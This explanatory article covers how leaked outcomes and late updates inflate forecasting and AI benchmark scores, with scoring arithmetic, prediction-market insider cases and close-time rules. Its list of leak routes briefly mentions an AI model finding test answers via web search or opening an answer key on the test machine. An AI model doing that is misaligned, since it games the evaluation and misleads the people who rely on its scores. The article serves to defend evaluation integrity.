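# Protecting AI forecasting and evaluation results from leaked information and late informed updates

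## What leaked and late information does to a score

A forecasting score compares the probabilities someone gave with what then happened. Governments, companies and researchers use such scores to decide whose forecasts to trust and how capable an AI model is. A score is evidence of skill only if the forecaster, or the model taking a test, did not already have the answer. A leak is outcome-relevant information that reaches a forecaster or model before the rules of the exercise allow it. A late informed update is a change of forecast by someone who already knows or nearly knows the outcome while the question is still open. Both improve scores without improving foresight, and a handful of cases can change the order of a close leaderboard.

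### What the scores should measure

A forecasting question asks about a future event in terms exact enough that readers will agree afterwards on whether it happened. For example, it might ask whether Brent crude will pass $140 a barrel before a given date. Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, considers the question of when the United States will "collapse" too inexact. Forecasters enter probabilities, the platform records the outcome (it "resolves" the question), and each forecaster gets a score. A score on one question reveals very little about a forecaster's judgement, but the average over hundreds of questions is a fair measure of it.

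In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, observers read the price as a 70% probability. A trader's profit should reflect better information or judgement than other traders had, and the price record shows how accurate the market is as a whole.

With either method, everyone has to wait for the event. A backtest avoids the wait by asking an AI model about events that have already happened, as if it were still an earlier date, called the as-of date. Researchers treat the result as an estimate of how well the model would predict future events. However, the model's training data may run past the as-of date and describe the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Zhang and Stadie (2026) set out to measure this problem in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

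A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an answer key, on which developers compare models. The score should measure an ability that carries over to other tasks, but a model trained on the answer key shows only recall. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is a benchmark of forecasting questions that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people whose accuracy stood out in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The ForecastBench (2025) conference presentation explained that fixed sets of such questions become outdated once models' training data run past the dates on which the questions resolved. The institute therefore keeps issuing new questions about future events.

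### The clocks

Suppose a platform asks in May whether a lab's next model will score at least 80% on a named benchmark. The question writer guesses that the model will launch in mid-June and sets the closing date based on that guess. The dates below are invented.

| Moment | In the example | Who can know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome fixed | 2 June, noon: the lab's test run ends with a score of 83% | Nobody, until someone opens the results file |
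| Insiders know | 2 June, evening | The evaluation staff, then managers, the press office and perhaps a few journalists |
| Public-knowledge time | 12 June, 16:00: the lab publishes the score | Anyone who reads the announcement |
| Close time | 13 June, midnight: the platform stops accepting forecasts | Anyone |
| Resolution time | 15 June: a moderator records Yes | Anyone |

For ten days, only insiders know the outcome. An insider is someone whose job or personal ties give them access to the outcome before the public has it. If an evaluation engineer moves a forecast from 70% to 99% on 3 June, and the rules bar the use of inside information, the change is both a leak and a late informed update. For another 32 hours, from the afternoon of 12 June to midnight on the 13th, anyone who reads the news can make the same update. This breaks no rule and involves no leak, but it shows no foresight.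 The last two days, between close and resolution, do no harm because nobody can forecast in them. If the platform had left the question open until a moderator resolved it, forecasters could have kept improving their scores without foresight for those two days.

The top of the table is less clear-cut than it looks. Once the lab stops changing the model, its score is largely settled, even before anyone runs the test. Staff who saw an earlier version reach 79% in April already knew a good deal about the final score. Because inside knowledge tends to build up over weeks, the definition of a late informed update has to include outcomes that are "nearly known".

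ForecastBench has a much tighter schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* explains that the institute samples the questions ten days ahead, publishes them at midnight UTC and accepts forecasts until one second before the next midnight. That leaves little time to update on news, but it does nothing about an entrant who knew an outcome before the questions appeared. Other platforms keep questions open for months, and the damage from a late update then depends on how the platform weights time. On Metaculus, a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood, according to the platform's *Scores FAQ*.

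### The Brier score and proper scoring

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

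The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. In an example from Metaculus, a platform asks whether a fair die will land on six and scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest answer of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

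With the Brier score the arithmetic comes out differently. If the forecaster's true probability is *p*, a report of *f* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the reported probability *f*, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. The forecaster's expected penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when *p* is 70%. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

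Proper scoring rules don't protect against leaks, because they reward forecasters for reporting what they believe regardless of how they came to believe it. An insider's true probability is close to 0 or 1, and the insider gets the best expected score by reporting it.

### Five answers in a hundred

A forecaster who answers 70% on 100 questions, each with a true chance of 70%, has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster learns five of the answers in advance and reports them with certainty, those five questions score zero. The other 95 still have an expected average of 0.21, so the overall expected score falls to 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.1995, an improvement of 0.0105 due to the leak.

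Nobody could see the leak's effect from the score alone, because luck moves an average over 100 questions like these by about 0.018 in either direction (one standard deviation). Over repeated tournaments, luck evens out, but a recurring leak keeps improving the score because correct answers always help.

The size of the gain depends on which answers leak. Leaked answers about five events that happened, as the forecaster already thought likely, are worth 0.0045. Leaked answers about five that failed to happen are worth 0.0245, more than five times as much. Zhang and Stadie conclude more generally that leaks inflate AI models' scores most where the outcome was a surprise. They also show that a partial leak gives a disproportionate share of the benefit. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the truth, the error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of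 its original size, and the squared error to (1 − *w*)². A hint that moves the forecast halfway therefore gives 75% of the benefit of the full answer, and five such hints would be worth about 0.0079 in the example. This assumes that the hints point the right way, since a garbled rumour can make the forecast worse.

Whether 0.0105 is a lot depends on how far apart the competitors are. In March 2026 superforecasters led ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.103 for the best AI systems, according to Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Five known answers would have covered about 60% of that gap. A comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives another yardstick: the best score by an AI model improved by 0.015 in a year, so the leak in the example is worth some eight months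 of progress. (These are scores that the institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, so the comparison is rough.)

The gaps have since narrowed. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On those questions, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) put Cassi AI's system at −0.0220 and the superforecasters at −0.0173 as of 11 August, where zero is the accuracy of the market price and lower is better. The difference of 0.0047 is less than half the gain from five answers in the example.

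That somewhat overstates the leak's effect in practice, because ForecastBench's questions are easier than a long run of questions that each get a 70% forecast. Dominus found that half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and the market's average Brier score is about 0.077. Knowing a random 5% of the answers lowers that average by about 5%, or 0.004, slightly less than the gap between the two leaders. A cheater who could choose which answers to learn would pick the uncertain questions and gain more.

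A single answer can change a score more when there are fewer questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts and market prices for 16 contests as they stood the day before the election. Good Judgment's forecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, but the company sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the result. Alaska was still undecided, and the company calculated that its own score would rise to 0.108 if the other candidate won there. That increase of 0.022 is larger than the 0.015 gap between the two scores, although Polymarket's score would have risen by even more.

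Under logarithmic scoring, one leaked answer can add more to a score than the gap between competitors. In the most recent Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and AI bots, the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this lead was far from statistically significant. If those points work like Metaculus' Peer score, which is 100 times a difference in log scores, then a forecaster who would honestly have given 70% on a question gains 61 points on average by learning the answer. Over 100 questions, that adds 0.61 points per question, more than twice the professionals' lead.

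In a tournament, a leak also hurts the other entrants. Peer scores on a question sum to zero, so any points one forecaster gains from a leak come out of the others' scores. Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, so a forecaster who doubles their total with leaked answers quadruples their weight in the division.

ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, instead of the raw Brier score, so that higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. The leak in the example raises the index from 54.2% to 55.3%. The index is not quite strictly proper, though Kučinskas and colleagues call it that as well. On a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which their own footnote shows to be improper, but the distortion becomes tiny over hundreds of questions.

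### When information is a leak and when it is good research

In the example of the lab's unpublished test, one forecaster moves to 95% after studying the scores of the lab's earlier models and noticing how fast rival models have improved. An engineer moves to 95% after opening the results file. They get the same score, though the forecaster has done what a tournament exists to reward. The difference between them lies entirely in the rules about who may use which information.

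Those rules vary widely. The Metaculus rules for a 2025 policy tournament with RAND, a research organisation, encourage entrants to update their forecasts when information changes, and forbid bots. The platform's general competition rules let human entrants use AI tools, but exclude employees of Metaculus and its partners, and their immediate families and households. Manifold Markets, a platform for user-made markets, has advised that trading on fresh news is not a problem where a bet's payout is fixed when the bet is made. For its free-response markets, which worked differently, it told question writers to close trading before the result became clear, because early bettors would otherwise lose out to better-informed latecomers.

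For each market question, ForecastBench's prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus compared the benchmark's own baseline models with and without that price. Their median Brier Index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% to every question. Using the price is legitimate because the rules supply it, but in a contest meant to test unaided judgement it would be a leak, and a far bigger one than leaking five answers in a hundred. The price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the price from ten days earlier, so ten days of ordinary news improved the score by 0.0076.

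In a backtest, a date separates legitimate information from leaked information. Zhang and Stadie split a model's score into skill, recency and leakage. Recency is legitimate because training data cover some periods better than others, and a model will do better on events close to the end of its data even if it has never seen their outcomes. Leakage comes from what the model learned about the outcomes themselves. Recency and leakage can produce the same pattern of scores, which makes them hard to tell apart.

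The organiser's purpose also matters. A company that runs an internal market to find out whether a product will ship on time may want the engineers who know to trade, because their trades make the price more accurate. But those trades ruin the market as a test of who can forecast. The organiser has to choose between these purposes before the question opens, because calling information a leak afterwards, when the rules didn't exclude it, amounts to adding a new rule.

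### How leaks and late information get in

- Insiders can forecast or trade on an outcome before the public has it, or tell someone else who does.
- People who receive a result early under an embargo, a rule against disclosing or using it before a set time, can break the embargo.
- Once a result is public, anyone can enter it as a forecast for as long as the question stays open.
- Forecasters with no inside knowledge can copy a price or crowd forecast that an informed person has already moved.
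- The training data of a backtested model can run past the as-of date and contain the outcome, or reports from which it follows.
- A search tool in a backtest can return pages that someone wrote or edited after the as-of date.
- A model with web access can find the test questions or their answers during the evaluation, which is known as search-time contamination.
- An answer key can sit in a public file that later enters training data, or somewhere on the test machine where the model can open it.

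## How insiders and manipulators have moved prediction markets

Besides forecasting well, traders can profit from a prediction market, or mislead the people who read its prices, in three ways. They can trade on secret information, which pushes the price toward the truth. They can trade without any information, just to move the price, which usually pushes it away from the truth. Or they can alter the outcome, or the source used to settle the market, so that their bet wins.

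Most of the known cases involve secret information, and most took place on Polymarket, where people trade in cryptocurrency through pseudonymous accounts called wallets. Anyone can look up what a wallet bought and when, but not who owns it. In many cases, therefore, the trading pattern is suspicious but no suspect has been identified.

### Bets on AI launches and Google's search rankings

In the 40 hours before OpenAI announced the launch of its web browser in October 2025, 13 new wallets opened and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* takes these figures from Wired, which got them from the data company Unusual Whales. Unusual Whales also flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets that looked like trades by someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on when GPT-5 and the video generator Sora would come out.

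The timing suggests that insiders may have placed the bets, but the figures don't show who owned the wallets. Outsiders can find signs of an upcoming launch, such as event invitations or new code in an app. It would also help to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong date, since a search that starts from the winners will always find some bettors who look prescient.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that in the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. Four of the accounts made a combined profit of a little over $13,000. The suspicion of insider trading is weaker here, because the sums were small and the bettors didn't need to know the exact release date.

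The strongest evidence against anyone at OpenAI came in February 2026, when the company dismissed an employee after an internal investigation. It found that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report summarised by Gizmodo. OpenAI did not name the employee. The dismissal does not link that person to the browser wallets or the GPT-5.2 accounts, but it shows that, by the company's own account, the suspicion about OpenAI staff was right at least once.

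Similar suspicions arose after a trader made about $1.2 million by predicting Google's Year in Search rankings before their release. On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google information security engineer with using inside information to place such bets, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), names the engineer as Michele Spagnuolo and the account as AlphaRaccoon. In charges that remain unproved, prosecutors allege that he used unpublished search data to bet that the musicians Kendrick Lamar and d4vd, among others, would appear in the rankings. On 2 September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in essence that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says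 He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Spagnuolo worked in information security. If the charges are right, staff with access to the data could know the result, not only the team that compiled the list. An organiser who asks a lab only for the names of its evaluation team could miss the same sort of insider. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG also reportedly faces charges over bets on companies that the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

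### Bets on military operations

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces, helped plan and carry out the raid and bet on it beforehand. According to the indictment of 23 April, he had signed nondisclosure agreements covering the mission as recently as 8 December 2025. On 26 December he opened a Polymarket account under the name Burdensome-Mix, as Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports.

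The account placed about 13 bets between 27 December and 2 January, on Maduro's removal and on US forces entering Venezuela. It staked $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881, according to Sanchez (2026), in *Soldier's Trial Over $400,000 Bet on Maduro's Capture Begins*. Inquisitr gives the stake as $33,934, while *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by the law professors Mitts and Ofir, puts it at $38,500 and the profit at roughly $485,000. If the trader held every contract until it paid out, all these figures imply an average price of seven to eight cents for a contract that paid $1, or a market probability of about one in thirteen.

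The first US criminal trial over alleged insider trading on a prediction market began with jury selection in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to five charges, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The trial should last about two weeks. He also faces a civil suit from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator.

The defence argues in part that the bets were gambling and therefore not "swaps", a type of contract covered by insider trading law. Judge Margaret Garnett left that question for the trial, and the answer could determine three of the five charges. At a hearing in October, a defence lawyer argued that Maduro's fall had no direct economic consequence, and the judge asked about Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

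Van Dyke's lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, but they say that the relevant information was already public. This part of the defence matters more to anyone who uses prices as evidence. If a careful outsider could have worked out that a raid was likely, seven cents was too low a price and the bets reflected good research rather than a leak. The trading record looks the same either way, so a court has to establish what the trader knew.

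Eight weeks after the raid, on 28 February, the United States and Israel struck Iran. In the preceding hours, six newly created wallets bought contracts in the market "US strikes Iran by February 28?" at prices as low as ten cents, and together earned about $1.2 million. Mitts and Ofir also describe an account called Magamyman, which made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market implied a 17% chance of a strike. It made a profit of about $553,000. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, cites Mitts and Ofir but places the six-wallet trades before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024. That must be a mistake, because Mitts and Ofir date the trades to February 2026 and the contract concerned an American strike on Iran.

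Insider trading is still only suspected, not proven, in the Iran trades. Mitts and Ofir, who also screened all of Polymarket for similar patterns, concede that such trades can be coincidences, or the winning part of a strategy whose losing parts nobody sees. In a separate case, Israeli prosecutors have indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to profit on Polymarket.

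The suspected insiders would not all have been equally sure of the outcome. Search rankings are settled once the year's data are in, but commanders can call off a raid and a company can postpone a launch. Someone who knew about the Venezuelan plan in late December might have put its chance of success by the end of January at 70%, which would still have made contracts at seven cents well worth buying.

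Many smaller secrets have also reached the markets. A user called romanticpaul bought heavily into contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. Traders on Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, picked the winner of the television contest *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The programme airs months after filming, so the crew and contestants know the result before viewers do. Kalshi fined a video editor who traded on information from his work for the YouTube producer MrBeast.

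A pseudonymous researcher, ZachXBT, had promised to name a company whose employees he suspected of insider trading, and in February 2026 Polymarket let customers bet on which company it would be. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Insider-Trading Bet May Have Attracted More Insiders* (2026) reported that profitable, well-timed bets soon appeared in that market too.

### Trading to move the price

A campaign might buy contracts on its own candidate to make victory look likely, or a company might trade to make its product look on schedule. These manipulators have no inside information, and they are willing to lose money if the price persuades someone. In theory, other traders should stop them. If an event has a 40% chance and a manipulator lifts the price to 55 cents, a trader who knows the true chance can sell at 55 cents and expect to make 15 cents per contract. Whether that happens depends on how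 many such traders are watching, and experimenters have tested it in three quite different settings.

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market in which subjects traded an asset that could be worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader received a clue that ruled out one wrong value, so the traders could identify the true value only by combining their clues. In some rounds, the experimenters also paid half the traders a bonus for a higher price. These traders bid higher, but prices were no less accurate, because the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. However, those other traders knew that manipulators were present and which way they wanted to push the price, and traders in a real market rarely know either.

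For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, and tracked the prices afterwards. They did this during the 2000 US presidential campaign. They also studied suspected attacks on other election markets, going back to the Wall Street betting of the late nineteenth century. The trades and attacks moved prices at first, but the prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. Rhode and Strumpf found little evidence that anyone could manipulate these markets for more than a short time. However, a presidential election draws far more attention than almost any other question, and many people can check the price against polls.

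Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested manipulation in markets that get much less attention. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), they randomly shocked the prices of 817 markets on Manifold, which runs mainly on play money, and then collected prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

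These results are consistent if the correction of a wrong price depends on how many informed people find it worthwhile to trade against it. Traders correct the price in a market on a presidential election, but the price in a market on an obscure benchmark score, with a dozen traders and no polls, may stay wrong for weeks. Play money probably makes this worse because traders earn no money by correcting a price, so Rasooly and Rozzi's figures may overstate the problem for real-money markets of the same size.

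Pushing a market's price away from the true probability raises (worsens) its expected Brier score by the square of the distance. Moving a price from a true 40% to 45% adds only 0.0025, while moving it to 55% adds 0.0225. A small push therefore barely affects a market's accuracy record, but it can still move the price across 50% and change the headline about which outcome is more likely.

### Changing the outcome or its source

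Some traders can make their own forecast come true. For example, a candidate who bets on losing can stop campaigning. Kalshi banned a former candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own candidacy, and it later suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. These penalties were for placing the bets and don't show that any of the candidates altered a result.

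Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, showed how easily an insider can change a market's outcome. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words the company would use in its October 2025 earnings call. At the end of the call, Armstrong mentioned the markets and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3", which settled several contracts. He was joking, and there is no sign that he had bet on the outcome. But traders who had studied Coinbase's past calls lost to those who had bet on every word.

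Manipulators can also target the source that settles a market. In November 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad depended on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. Shortly before the contract settled, the map showed a Russian advance that the institute later removed, calling the edit unauthorized. The entry was false, but these facts don't establish whether the person who made it had placed a bet. AI benchmark scores are vulnerable in much the same way when a market settles on a leaderboard that one employee can edit.

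Readers can't tell from a price alone whether it reflects forecasting or the actions of insiders and manipulators. If someone who controls the outcome buys at 10 cents, pushes the price to 90 cents and then makes the event happen, the market will have a very good Brier score.

### Whether insiders should trade

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has publicly defended informed traders. In 2025 he told Axios he liked that the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Asked about insiders on *60 Minutes*, he said it was good for people to have an edge. There is a serious argument for this view, since prediction markets exist to collect knowledge scattered among many people. An employee may know that a launch will be delayed when the public doesn't, and if that employee can't trade, the price stays wrong for longer.

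Polymarket's rules have since moved away from Coplan's position. In March 2026 the platform published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome, according to *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026).

The military cases show a weakness in the accuracy argument. Insiders earn $1 minus the purchase price on each winning contract, so they have a strong incentive to hide what they know until they have finished buying. Burdensome-Mix placed its largest trades only hours before the US government announced the raid, and 71 minutes before the news from Iran, the market still stood at 17%. If insiders were trading in these markets, the public learned very little from their trades until it was too late to be of much use.

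If the prices had moved further, they would have raised a different problem. A jump to 90% the night before a raid alerts the target as well as the public. For a military secret, the disclosure that defenders count as a benefit is therefore also the harm that critics fear. The trade-off looks better for a delayed product, where the damage is commercial and customers gain from knowing. But the secret still belongs to someone else, as it did when a market revealed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk before its publication.

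Critics also object that one trader's profit on a contract is another's loss. The $409,881 in the Maduro case came from people who sold at seven cents without knowing that a raid was planned. Mitts and Ofir call such transfers regressive because they move money from ordinary customers to people with privileged access. Defenders can reply that everyone in a betting market accepts the risk of facing a better-informed opponent. That reply is fair when the opponent has studied harder, but it is less convincing when the opponent has inside information, because Polymarket's terms require every user to agree not to use it, as Judge Garnett pointed out in October.

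The most interesting objection is that insiders could make prices less accurate in the long run, by driving other traders away. The reasoning follows a model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985. Take an event with a 20% chance on public evidence, and a trader, known as a market maker, who offers to buy or sell at posted prices. Suppose that one customer in ten knows the outcome and the other nine buy or sell at random. The market maker then receives a buy order with probability 0.55 if the event is going to happen, and 0.45 if it isn't. Given a buy order, the chance of the event is

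(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 23.4%.

Given a sell order, the probability is 17.0%. To break even, the market maker has to sell at 23.4 cents and buy at 17.0, so an ordinary customer loses about three cents relative to the fair price whether buying or selling. If three customers in ten are insiders, the market maker has to sell at 31.7 cents and buy at 11.9. An analyst who correctly estimates the chance at 25% can then no longer profit by trading, so the market price won't reflect that estimate.

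There is little sign of such an exodus so far. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket runs to tens of billions of dollars a month, according to Parisi (2026), in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. But sports make up much of the business on these platforms, and total volume says little about whether careful outsiders still trade on military raids or model launches. What the record does suggest is that markets can do well without permitting insiders. Mitts and Ofir cite a Federal Reserve Board study of February 2026 in which Kalshi's prices for inflation and GDP releases matched or beat professional forecasts, and Kalshi bans insider trading. (A ban doesn't guarantee that none took place.)

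### A better forecast and a worse test

Suppose the Iran market's 17% was the best estimate anyone could make from public evidence. An insider's purchases then lift the price to 60%, a made-up figure, and the event happens.

| Forecaster | Basis for the forecast | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Public evidence | 17% | 0.689 |
| Market | Public evidence plus the insider's purchases | 60% | 0.160 |
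| Copier | The market price | 60% | 0.160 |
| Insider | The secret | 99% | 0.0001 |

Only the analyst forecast from public evidence, and the analyst ranks last. A newspaper or government that wants the best available probability should use the 60%, wherever it came from. But the market's lead of 0.529 on this question doesn't show whether markets forecast better than analysts. Averaged over 100 questions, this one leak would still add 0.0053 to the market's lead, more than the gap between the two leaders on ForecastBench's market questions in August.

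Such leaks are also more common on questions with surprising outcomes, because insiders can profit more from them. If the price is 17 cents, an insider who knows that the event will happen can make a profit of almost five times the stake. An insider who knows that it won't happen has to pay 83 cents for the opposite contract and makes only 20%. Questions with surprising outcomes are also the ones on which a leak improves the score most.

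A long record of profits also doesn't show whether an individual trader is skilled or has inside information. Nechepurenko notes that a common statistical test of trading skill can't distinguish someone who is good at finding mispriced basketball bets from someone who trades on classified information, because both keep choosing the right side.

If a market's past accuracy came partly from traders who already knew about raids and product launches, its record is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether AI systems will reach a given capability by 2030. Those are often the questions people most want markets to forecast.

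## Setting close times and closing questions retroactively

The simplest protection against late informed updates is to close a question before anyone knows the outcome. This works well for an event with a set date. For other events, the organiser has to guess a close time, or wait for the outcome and then close the question retroactively by moving the close time back. On many questions, a retroactive close gives forecasters an incentive to report a probability they don't believe, even though the method looks fair.

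### Choosing a close time

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend when to close questions in three situations. If the event has a fixed time, like a match or a scheduled data release, the question should close immediately before it. If the time is unknown but doesn't affect the outcome, such as whether a rocket launch succeeds, the writer should state in advance that the question will close retroactively, at a suitable time before the launch. If the event might not happen before a deadline, the question should stay open until shortly before that deadline.

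Closing a question "immediately before" protects against people who read the news, but not against insiders. If the question is about a benchmark score, an organiser worried about insiders can close it before the lab runs the test, but the forecasts will then miss anything forecasters would have learned in the meantime. On ForecastBench's market questions, ten days of news made a difference of about 0.008 in Brier score. An early draft policy by Metaculus described the same trade-off from the forecasters' side, saying that a late close gives some "free" points and an early one frustrates people who still have something to add.

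The draft also covered outcomes that become clearer gradually, such as whether the number of confirmed cases of an illness will pass a threshold by a given date. It suggested closing these questions about two-thirds of the way through or later. Organisers can still do that if they fix the closing date before the question opens.

Time zones cause avoidable confusion about deadlines. Metaculus treats a date without a time zone as UTC. If a lab in San Francisco publishes a score at 18:00 on 30 June, it is already 1 July in UTC, so the score comes too late for a question about events "before July 1".

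### What a late update earns

Suppose a question stays open for 30 days and resolves Yes. A forecaster gives 60% from the start, learns the result twelve hours before the close, and moves to 99%. How much that update improves the forecaster's score depends almost entirely on the scoring method.

| Scoring method | Brier score without the update | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast before the close | 0.160 | 0.0001 |
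| Time average, all days equal | 0.160 | 0.157 |
| Time average, weight growing in proportion to time elapsed | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Time average, weight growing exponentially (by a factor of *e* each day) | 0.160 | 0.097 |
| Forecast standing on day 10 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

If every day is weighted equally, the new forecast counts for half a day out of 30, so the score is (29.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.0001) / 30 = 0.157. If only the last forecast counts, the score is 0.0001, and the forecaster gets the full benefit of knowing the answer.

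Scoring a single forecast is still reasonable if the organiser picks a safe moment. Metaculus calls this a spot score and normally takes it when the platform first reveals the crowd's forecast. It also uses spot scores in a contest that compares professional forecasters with bots. In one season, each question stayed open for only an hour and a half, which left little time for news to arrive. Researchers who take a probability from a market price also have to choose when to take it.

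The growing weights come from *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), which argues that forecasting gets easier as evidence accumulates, so a late mistake is better evidence of a forecaster's ability than an early one. Using data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, the paper recommends weights that grow in proportion to time, partly because superforecasters do better under that rule than under the alternatives. Their better performance is weaker support for the rule than it seems, because superforecasters update often and a rule that favours late accuracy will favour anyone who keeps up with the news. Still, proportional weights add little to the value of a leak in the last twelve hours, while exponential weights add a great deal.

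Entering late can improve a score even more than updating late. Schuler and colleagues point out that much of the research on forecasting tournaments averages each person's errors only over the days on which that person had a forecast. Someone who first enters the question twelve hours before the close, at 99%, scores 0.0001 and beats everybody who spent the month working on it. A few studies fill the missing days with the group's average score, which removes most of the advantage but still gives latecomers credit for other people's work. Treating the missing days as a forecast of 50% is stricter, and gives the newcomer 0.246 if all days count equally. Metaculus does much the same by awarding no points for the time before a first forecast.

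But time averaging makes an update worth little only if the update comes late in the question's life. If the event happens on day 10 and the question stays open until day 30, everyone can forecast 99% for the last 20 days, and a forecaster who stayed at 60% until the event ends with a score of 0.053. The organiser therefore has to stop scoring at the event. Forecasters' incentives then depend on how the organiser treats the remaining 20 days.

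### Why an early Yes must not count for more

The problem appears even on a question that lasts two days. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of happening on the second. The true probability is 75% when the question opens and drops to 50% if the first day passes without the event. Forecasters can enter a new forecast each morning.

If the event happens on day one, nobody makes a second forecast. A retroactive close would shorten the question to one day, and the first forecast would then make up the whole score, as if it had counted for both days. Write *f* for that first forecast. It contributes to the expected Brier score in three ways:

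- The event happens on day one (50%). The forecast counts in full and costs (1 − *f*)².
- The event happens on day two (25%). The forecast counts for half the score and costs ½(1 − *f*)².
- The event doesn't happen (25%). The forecast again counts for half and costs ½*f*².

Together these come to

0.625(1 − *f*)² + 0.125*f*²,

which is smallest when *f* = 0.625 / 0.75 = 83%. A forecaster who knows that the chance is 75% does better by saying 83%.

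Metaculus avoids this with what it calls score truncation. The question keeps its original length of two days. If the event happens on day one, the first forecast counts for one day, as it would have anyway, and everyone scores zero for the second day. The penalty for a day-one event is then only ½(1 − *f*)², the expected score becomes 0.375(1 − *f*)² + 0.125*f*², and the best forecast is 75%.

More generally, if a forecast counts *a* times as much when the answer is Yes as when it is No, the best report under the Brier score is

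*ap* / (*ap* + 1 − *p*)

instead of the true probability *p*. In the two-day example, *a* is 5/3. Weights can differ between days without doing any harm, as long as the organiser fixes them in advance and the outcome can't change them. The length of the question has to be fixed in the same way.

The distortion can be very large on longer questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the rule used by Good Judgment Open and other platforms running on Cultivate Labs software. The rule weighted each score by the share of the question's duration in which the forecaster took part, but counted that duration only up to the resolution. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that, on a question that resolves No after a year if the event hasn't happened. The first two weeks then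 count 26 times as much if the question resolves Yes early as they do if it resolves No, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by initially reporting 74% instead of 10%.

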